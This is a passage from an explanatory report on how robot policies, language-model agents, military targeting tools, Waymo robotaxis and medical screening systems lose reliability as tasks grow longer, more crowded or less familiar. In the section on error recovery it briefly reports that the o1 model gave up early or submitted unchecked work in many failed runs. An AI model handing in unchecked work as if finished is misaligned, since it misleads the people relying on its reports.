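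Collisions occurred in 19 percent of runs on single-skill tasks and 32 percent of runs on chained ones. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to failed runs, because successful runs with a collision made up 9 percent of all runs in both groups. Most of the extra collisions did happen in failed runs, but successful runs were also somewhat more likely to include a collision on chained tasks. Fewer chained runs succeeded, so the same 9 percent amounted to about 18 percent of successful runs, compared with 13 percent on single-skill tasks.

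Ambiguous instructions also made a large difference. When Yang and colleagues replaced their standard instructions with vaguer ones for the same tasks and scenes, π0.5's success fell from 28.0 to 15.3 percent. In the RoboPRO tests, more roundabout instructions lowered the three policies' success by 6 to 8 points, while unfamiliar objects and surfaces changed it by no more than a point. Success was slightly higher with blur, altered lighting and a shaking camera, which may be chance.

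### More robots

Extra robots are harder to deal with than extra objects because robots move. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) simulates warehouse robots that can deadlock, meaning they block one another so that none can continue. The dissertation compares two learned policies with two classical planners, which need no training.

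The learned policies came from two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. All the robots share one policy, and each applies it to its own observations. The two planners were conflict-based search (CBS), which works out collision-free paths for all the robots before any of them moves, and MA-A*, which searches for routes while the robots are moving. Müller first ran four robots in each layout from 100 random sets of starting points and goals, with a one-minute limit on computing time.

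| Layout | MA-A* | CBS | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse with blocks of shelves | 100% | 83% | 96% | 90% |
| The same with dead ends | 23% | 33% | 100% | 88% |
| Warehouse with slanted aisles | 44% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Production hall | 34% | 77% | 97% | 93% |

Dead ends alone cut MA-A*'s success rate from 100 to 23 percent, so a system that doesn't use learning can also be brittle. The planners' one advantage was shorter solutions. When CBS found a solution in the block warehouse, that solution typically took 18 time steps, compared with 22.5 for PPO.

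Müller then added robots without retraining the policies, which had been trained with 4 robots. In the block warehouse, MA-A*'s success rate fell below 50 percent at 6 robots, and it never succeeded with more than 8. CBS had moderate success rates with up to 9 robots and never succeeded with more than 13. PPO's success rate stayed high with up to 8 robots, then declined and reached zero beyond 17, while IMPALA's reached zero at 16. In the production hall, success rates reached zero at 8 robots for MA-A*, 13 for CBS, 17 for IMPALA and 18 for PPO.

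Crowding can therefore make planners collapse as well as learned policies, and here the planners collapsed first. The likely reasons differ. CBS has to find compatible paths for all the robots at once. If each robot can wait or move in four directions, four robots have 5⁴ = 625 joint moves per step, while thirteen have 1.2 billion. CBS would probably solve more cases if it had more than a minute to search, but extra computing time would not help a trained policy, which only has to look up its next move.

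The larger number of robots that might fail does not fully explain the learned policies' decline. If each robot's chance of arriving had stayed the same as in the four-robot test, and the robots had not affected one another, PPO would still have succeeded in about 83 percent of cases with eighteen robots. It succeeded in none, so the robots must have been getting in each other's way. Part of the decline may also come from unfamiliarity, since the policies were trained with no more than four robots at a time. Testing a policy trained with twelve robots would help separate the two causes.

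Dependence on familiar layouts does seem specific to learning. Müller took a PPO policy trained only in the production hall and ran it 1,000 times in each of the four layouts. It succeeded in 34.3 percent of runs on average. If its success rate in the hall was still about 97 percent, it averaged only about 13 percent in the other three. A planner can do poorly in a new layout because the layout is hard, but not because it was trained in a different one. All of these results come from simulation.

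### More varied training

If unfamiliar conditions cause much of the decline, training on more varied conditions should reduce it. Li and colleagues tested this by training π0.5 on three sets of 8,000 demonstrations. They evaluated each version on 12 tasks, with 240 runs on clean surfaces and 240 on cluttered ones.

| Training demonstrations | Success, clean | Success, cluttered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 71.2% | 23.8% |
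| Half clean, half cluttered | 77.9% | 50.2% |
| Cluttered only | 66.7% | 55.4% |

Mixed training more than doubled success in clutter without reducing it on clean surfaces. Success was still 28 points lower in clutter than on clean surfaces, compared with 47 points lower for the policy trained only on clean scenes. The test used the same range of obstacle numbers as the training, so it doesn't show how the policy would perform with more obstacles. Rasouli and colleagues found that fine-tuning a policy on scenes with distractors helped with some effects of clutter more than others.

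Müller's attempt at varied training gave mixed results. Training on the slanted-aisle warehouse as well as the production hall, without increasing the total amount of training, raised PPO's average over the four test layouts from 34.3 to 57.9 percent and IMPALA's from 47.1 to 61.9 percent. The slanted-aisle warehouse was also one of the test layouts, so these gains may not show the better generalisation that Müller sees in them. A rise from near zero to near 100 percent on that layout alone would add almost 25 points to the average, enough to account for PPO's 23.6-point gain. Adding three small layouts full of narrow passages instead lowered PPO's average to 9.7 percent. Each policy came from a single training run, and another run might have given a different result.

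The firefighting simulation described earlier is a fairer test, because its last scenario was new to every coordinator. Çetinkaya and colleagues compared the coordinators with random tactics and with a simple fixed rule, again on 1,000 fires per scenario. They evaluated performance with the same measure they used as the reward, which is close to 1 when the aircraft contain a fire with little damage and usually negative when the fire escapes.

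| Tactics | Coastal town | Mountains | Greek island (new to all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both | 0.973 | 0.018 | 0.824 |
| Trained on mountains only | 0.943 | 0.017 | 0.785 |
| Trained on coast only | 0.972 | −0.113 | 0.381 |
| Fixed rule | 0.853 | −0.088 | 0.588 |
| Random tactics | 0.860 | −0.122 | 0.420 |

The coordinator trained only on the coast contained 98.1 percent of fires there but only 6.2 percent in the mountains, where random tactics contained 5.5 percent. On the island, it did worse than random tactics. The coordinator trained on both the coast and the mountains did best on the island, beating the coast-only coordinator by 0.44 but the mountain-only coordinator by just 0.04. Most of the benefit seems to have come from including the more demanding mountain scenario rather than from training on varied scenarios.

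The island results also weaken the earlier suspicion that an unfamiliar scenario code might have caused the coast-only coordinator's failure in the mountains. The island's code was presumably unfamiliar to all three coordinators, and two of them still did well. However, the researchers trained only one coordinator of each kind, so a difference as small as 0.04 could come from luck in training.

Another experiment varied only the fire's starting point within the mountain scenario. One coordinator trained on fires that always started at the same point, and another on fires that started anywhere within an area of four square kilometres. The first scored 0.927 on its familiar fire but −0.069 when the starting point varied. The second scored 0.017 on the varied fires, an improvement of 0.086. A high score on the fixed fire was therefore a poor guide to performance on other fires in the same mountains.

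The order of training mattered too. A coordinator trained on 75,000 coastal fires and then 75,000 mountain fires averaged 0.467 over the two scenarios, compared with 0.495 for one trained on both at once and 0.480 for the mountain-only coordinator. The first coordinator may have scored lower because it lost some of its coastal training while training on mountain fires.

Coordinators trained on varied scenarios still scored lower when conditions were harder. In hotter, drier and windier weather on the coast, the score of the coordinator trained on both scenarios fell from 0.973 to 0.380. Random tactics fell even further, from 0.860 to 0.116, so much of the coordinator's drop came from a fire too big for ten aircraft, not from a failure of learning. These results, too, come only from simulation, and the coordinators had perfect information about every fire.

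### The shape of the decline

Performance fell almost steadily with nearby objects in the study by Guru and colleagues. In the RoboPRO tests it dropped and then levelled off, and Müller's learned policies held up well to eight robots before declining to zero. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) contains a more sudden collapse. The study disturbed the robot's camera images at increasing levels, from L0 (clean) to L4, with 600 runs per policy at each level. OpenVLA's success rates were:

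| L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% | 6.8% | 0% |

A straight line through the first three results predicts about 68 percent at L3, ten times the actual figure. The ranking also changed: a policy called OFT was last on clean images, behind OpenVLA, but second at L3. In the RoboPRO tests the ranking stayed the same at every density, so a tester can't assume that a ranking will hold or that it will change.

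The shape of the curve depends partly on which levels researchers choose. L0 to L4 are labels rather than measured amounts, so more levels between L2 and L3 might have made the same collapse look gradual. The RoboPRO curve might also look different if it included results for one to five obstacles.

Averaging across tasks can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose a robot has ten tasks, and the first fails completely at one distractor, the second at two, and so on. Its average success then falls by a steady 10 points per distractor, although no single task declines steadily. A user who needs only the fourth task would see it succeed every time with three distractors and fail every time with four. A steady decline in a benchmark's average is therefore weak evidence that any one task will get worse gradually.

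Two policies' success rates can fall in different patterns, even on the same tasks and at the same levels of complexity. Yang and colleagues randomly shifted the starting positions of objects in two simple tasks, within ranges of 10, 20 and 30 centimetres. π0-FAST's success rate fell fairly gradually, from 55 to 40 to 35 percent. π0.5 succeeded in 95 percent of runs at both 10 and 20 centimetres but only 62.5 percent at 30, so a developer who stopped testing at 20 centimetres would have seen no decline.

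## Do language-model agents show the same pattern?

Language-model agents also become less reliable as their tasks grow longer and messier, but the length of task they can manage is rising quickly. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model combined with memory, tools and a loop that keeps calling the model. To fix a program, an agent might read the files, change one, run the program, read the error message and try again. Each output becomes part of the next input, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

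Six kinds of complexity matter most for agents: the length of the task, the number of instructions that apply at once, the number of tools, the amount of irrelevant text, the number of cooperating agents, and the messiness of real work. Messy work may lack a clear specification, depend on information nobody has written down, or produce results that can't be checked automatically.

### Time horizons

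The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person from about a second to 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

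The researchers paid skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and recorded how long they took. They then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 percent chance of success. It measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

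Horizons at 80 percent success are four to six times shorter than at 50 percent. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, they would be only 3.1 times shorter. The fitted curve of success against task length is therefore flatter than a constant failure rate would produce. With a ratio of five, the fitted curve gives a 23 percent chance of success on a task four times as long as the 50 percent horizon, whereas a constant failure rate gives 6 percent.

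One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help on the tasks with mixed results but not on those it always failed.

| Model | Release year | Task length at 50% success |
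|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

The two Claude figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last row reflects METR's November 2026 update, published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. Kwa and colleagues found that they doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little over threefold per year.

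The recent figures are much less precise than the older ones. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged set of tasks contained relatively few that the latest models could not do. When an agent passes nearly every task, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but Faisal reports that most of their human times are estimates, so "a work week" is a rough figure too.

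The analysis also affects the result. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any one model's horizon.

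Human time is also an imperfect measure of complexity. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

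### Untidy work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task is novel, has limited resources or takes place in changing surroundings. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

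A program could score even the messier tasks in that analysis, which is not true of most jobs. Kwa and colleagues also tried a few real problems from their own software. The software's maintainers needed less than five minutes to write simple comments in ten files, but an outside contractor took 93 minutes and the models failed in all 30 attempts. The researchers attribute the models' difficulty to the amount of context that real software requires. On these problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the models' success fitted the contractors' times much better. A task's "length" therefore depends heavily on whether researchers time maintainers or contractors.

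The November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR to use, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few judgement tasks to calculate a rate of improvement.

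OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the everyday work that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths, but people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November, OpenAI put the success rate at 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

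On METR's tasks, the best models reach a similar success rate at about 40 hours, 10 to 20 times as long as on OpenAI's. Untidiness could explain the gap, but so could the way task times were counted. Most of the times in METR's original set came from people who were new to the task, while most of those in the November set are estimates. If those estimates are also for a newcomer, and OpenAI's are for a researcher who already knows the code, the difference in speed between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the gap.

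The writer and investor Ramez Naam believes that agents are also improving more slowly at real work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80 percent of the time. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that the task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict.

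If Naam is right, untidiness both lowers agents' success rates and slows their improvement. But the comparison uses horizons that other people inferred from models' general benchmark scores, not METR's measurements of the same models. OpenAI also reports that its researchers gave the agents longer and higher-level tasks over time. If the researchers also chose harder tasks of each length as the agents improved, success rates would rise more slowly than the agents' ability. The evidence that untidiness lowers success rates is strong, but it is unclear whether it also slows improvement.

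### Carrying out a known plan

A long task usually requires an agent to work out a plan as well as follow it. The dictionary experiment by Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, tested only how well models follow a plan, because the researchers supplied both the plan and the facts. Larger models kept the running total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones made no mistakes on the first turn, so a test of single steps would not have shown the difference.

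Reasoning before answering made a large difference. In a version of the test where models had to carry out as many steps as possible in one turn, GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, 432. Both are 2025 models, so these numbers don't indicate the current limit. The results show that models can fail at long execution even when their planning is sound, and that developers can improve execution separately.

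Better recovery from errors has probably helped as well. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs by two older models. GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 runs, compared with 2 of 32 for the later o1. But o1 gave up early or submitted unchecked work in 16 of its failed runs, twice as many as GPT-4. This may be because o1's failures came from harder tasks.

### More instructions, tools and agents

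*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report that included a list of required words. Each word was one instruction, and the list grew step by step to 500. At 500, the best model included 68 percent of the words and omitted about 160. The strongest reasoning models were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then declined, so a test that stopped at 100 would have shown almost no weakness in them. Other models began to decline with much shorter lists.

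Because each instruction is trivial on its own, the decline comes from their number. The task is artificial, though, because the words in a list don't conflict or depend on one another as real instructions can.

Extra tools and irrelevant text cause similar problems. In *LongFuncEval*, also from 2025, Kate, Pedapati and colleagues gave models larger catalogues of tools to choose from, and performance fell by 7 to 85 percent, depending on the model. When the tools returned longer responses, with the answer among more irrelevant text, models became 7 to 91 percent worse at finding it. These ranges are so wide that one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

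Adding agents can improve or worsen performance, depending on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a 2025 study of 180 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

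This is probably because agents can research revenue, costs and competitors separately and then combine the results, but they can't divide up a chain of dependent steps in the same way. On such a chain, they put effort into messages that a single agent would not need. Errors also multiplied far more among agents that worked independently than in teams where a coordinator could check their work. Richard and colleagues add that some behaviour appears only when agents work together, and that testers may be unable to trace it to any one agent.

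All three studies are from 2025, and some of the models they tested were older. Newer models may handle longer lists and larger sets of tools, so the shapes of these declines are more useful than the exact numbers.

### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a much more abrupt failure. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *N* discs, the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 5 discs need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023.

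On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds solved none of the puzzles beyond a certain size. The reasoning models also wrote less reasoning as they approached this point, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The Apple researchers took the results as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' ability to reason.

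*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with the AI model Claude Opus as co-author, appeared within days and attributed the failures to the test. The models had to write out every move and could produce only about 64,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. In Apple's river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The reply pointed out that these puzzles have no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but Apple scored every attempt at them as a failure. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, they succeeded.

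The objection about river crossing is decisive for the unsolvable cases, although the one about output length explains less. At about ten tokens per move, 15 discs need some 330,000 tokens, far more than the limit. But 10 discs need only about 10,000, and the reasoning models were already failing at around 8 to 10 discs. Writing a program avoids the difficulty the puzzle was meant to test, because the computer then carries out the moves. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors.

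In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of Apple's tests with changes. They let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was very long, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. When given only river crossings that had a solution, the models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. The collapse Apple reported was therefore partly real for those models and partly caused by the test.

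*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a different design that removed the collapse altogether. The system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It gave the model the strategy, asked for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers. Voting cut the error rate per step enough for a very long chain to succeed. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result shows reliable execution rather than the discovery of a solution, but it does rule out a fixed limit on how many steps a system built from language models can carry out.

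A test's limits can also hide models' weaknesses or the differences between them, as METR found when its agents passed nearly all the tasks it had. To separate the test's limits from the model's, testers can check that every case has a solution, set the output limit above the length of the longest answer and record where the first error occurs. A model that makes an illegal move at step 100 of 1,023 has not run out of space, but one that stops at the output limit after 6,000 correct moves may have been able to finish.

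## What has happened when systems met harder operations?

Learned systems have also failed in real operations that were harder than their tests, but field cases rarely show exactly why. Often nobody has measured how the same system performed before conditions changed.

### Image recognition in Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and buildings in military imagery with AI. The first field trials, in the Middle East that December, used video from small ScanEagle drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time at first, and about 80 percent after roughly a week and several software updates.

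The Kyiv Independent relays lower figures for Maven that Bloomberg published in 2024. Soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time in various types of imagery, while Maven's accuracy was closer to 60 percent, and only 30 percent in snow. Finding tanks in mixed imagery is a different task from labelling objects in video from one type of drone, so the difference between 80 and 60 percent doesn't mean that Maven got worse.

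The drop in snow is more informative, but the figures don't include soldiers' accuracy in snow. If it also halved, to 42 percent, then the snow was probably hiding the tanks, and more training images might not help much. If it stayed near 84 percent, the tanks were visible and the model was missing them. The figures also omit the rate of false alarms, so Maven's precision is unknown.

Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg report, published a book about Maven in 2026. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, says that the models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This looks mainly like distribution shift, although jungle also hides parts of people.

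The algorithms also struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Whether the software should mark such a tank depends on who is using it. An analyst counting enemy losses wants wrecked tanks marked, while an officer choosing targets would rather they weren't.

These figures may be out of date. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven's main software platform has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. But that assessment measured staffing, and found that about 20 people using the platform could match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. CSIS gives no newer figure for recognition accuracy. The platform helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran. At that pace, even a 5 percent error rate after human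 review would mean 50 mistaken strikes in a day.

### Battle plans in the DASH exercises

In the summer of 2025, the US Air Force held an exercise in Las Vegas called DASH-2, in which crews had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided and built AI tools for it. Crews with the tools then competed against crews without them, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

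Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who helped run the exercise, said the software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster per plan. But Claude also said its plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, also reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, was a plan to use an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

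This error comes from an interaction between guidance type and weather. An infrared-guided weapon can be a good choice under a clear sky, and cloud affects satellite-guided weapons much less. Only the combination of infrared guidance and cloud fails. Testers who tried every weapon in clear weather, and then a satellite-guided weapon in every kind of weather, would not have found the problem.

Claude blamed the two weeks that developers had to build the tools, which left no time for "all the checks and balances". That is a fair defence of a prototype, and it means the exercise is weak evidence of what a finished product could do. He also didn't give the failure rate for the software's plans or the crews' plans, so DASH-2 doesn't show that the software was less reliable than the crews.

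The speed advantage is also smaller once somebody has to check the plans. Suppose an officer needs one minute to check each of the ten plans and finds that seven would work. The software and the officer together take about 87 seconds per usable plan. If all three human plans would work, the crews take 320 seconds per usable plan, so the advantage falls from 400 times to a little under four. Subtle errors reduce it further, because finding them takes more time and expertise.

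The other exercises in the series had better results. In DASH-1, earlier that summer, the Air Force reported that AI made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than humans made, according to Breaking Defense. For DASH-3, which began in September 2025, the Air Force reported that 97 percent of the best AI tool's plans were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans from human crews, who took about 19 minutes. This comparison favours the AI because it sets the best of several tools against human crews in general. The tasks also differed between exercises, so the three results don't form a trend. Still, if about half of the human plans in DASH-3 weren't viable, a few flawed AI plans in DASH-2 are less damning than they first appear.

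### Waymo in freeway construction zones

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began offering passengers freeway rides in California in November 2025. By then its cars had years of practice on freeways and far more on city streets, but they still had trouble when construction closed part of a freeway.

Waymo described the first incidents in a federal filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

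The second cause resembles the badly weighted objectives described earlier. It is usually right to avoid a hazard in the next lane and to stay out of a closed lane, but in these cases the car apparently could not do both and chose wrongly. Twelve of the 13 incidents happened on two days, probably because all the cars run the same software and share its flaws.

Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. With the update, the cars recognize construction zones better, slow down when they might be in one, and respond better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo resumed freeway driving on June 25 and freeway passenger rides on July 29, starting in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

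On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles saw a pattern of "recurrent incursions" that earlier fixes had not stopped. The department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

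The update did not eliminate the fault. We can't tell whether it helped, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly before and after it. Three failures would be a rate of 10 percent over 30 closures, but 0.01 percent over 30,000. Without those numbers, we can't properly check Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents", or the regulator's description.

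### How the average can still be good

Waymo also reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82 percent fewer. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) covers both this record and the freeway ban. The low crash rate and the ban can be compatible for several reasons.

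The most basic limitation is that the comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and it also excludes freeways from the human benchmark. The 82 percent figure therefore provides no evidence about freeway construction zones. The data also end in June, before the November incidents.

The comparison also counts only crashes. A car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash, even if workers had to jump out of its way. In March 2026 a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and such delays also rarely appear in the federal crash data, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026).

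Even an average that included these zones might barely change. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a construction closure, and Waymo's cars have injury crashes there at 100 times the average human rate, or 377 per million miles. The overall rate would be:

0.9999 × 0.67 + 0.0001 × 377 ≈ 0.71 crashes per million miles

That is still 81 percent below the human rate. A passenger choosing how to cross the city should care mostly about the average, but a road worker's risk depends only on the rate in work zones.

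Waymo's safety record is fairly well supported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). This study also left out freeways, because driverless Waymos did not use them at the time.

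| City | Injury crashes, Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

The table is not a good test of how Waymo copes with busier cities. The IIHS sample in Austin was small, and the two columns cover different crashes in different years. In Waymo's analysis, its own injury-crash rate varies little between these cities, from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo compares best with human drivers in San Francisco mainly because they crash so often there.

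Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Many of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total and that dividing the miles by version would leave too little data for each one. Both are right, so even a very long record is weaker evidence about the current version than its length suggests.

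### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also stay accurate and still fail to do its job. Google developed a model that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. In earlier tests, its sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) both exceeded 90 percent.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of nurses using the system in 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses had to photograph patients' eyes in a dark room so that the pupils would open wide, but only two clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Of the 1,838 images that nurses submitted in the first six months, the system rejected 21 percent as too poor to grade. Patients with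 rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some made a long journey and learned that nothing was wrong.

Slow internet connections caused further delays, because the clinics had to upload every image. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

Rejecting poor images worked as a safety feature: unlike the Air Force's target-recognition program, the model did not report high confidence in answers that were mostly wrong. But the developers' accuracy figures applied only to the images it accepted. If the rejected images were as likely to show disease as the others, a model with 90 percent sensitivity on accepted images would have identified only 0.79 × 0.90, or about 71 percent, of all cases by itself.

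Beede and colleagues observed and interviewed staff but did not measure the model's accuracy in the clinics. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later measured it in 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022). The system had a sensitivity of 91.4 percent and a specificity of 95.4 percent for sight-threatening disease, so the model's accuracy carried over to the clinics. The problems reported in 2020 came from rooms, cameras and internet connections, and retraining the model on more photographs from good cameras would not have fixed any of them.

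### Mammography in Sweden

AI has also performed well in everyday medical use. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending routine breast screening to either standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

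*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that radiologists with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. In earlier results from the trial, the AI procedure cut the number of readings by 44 percent.

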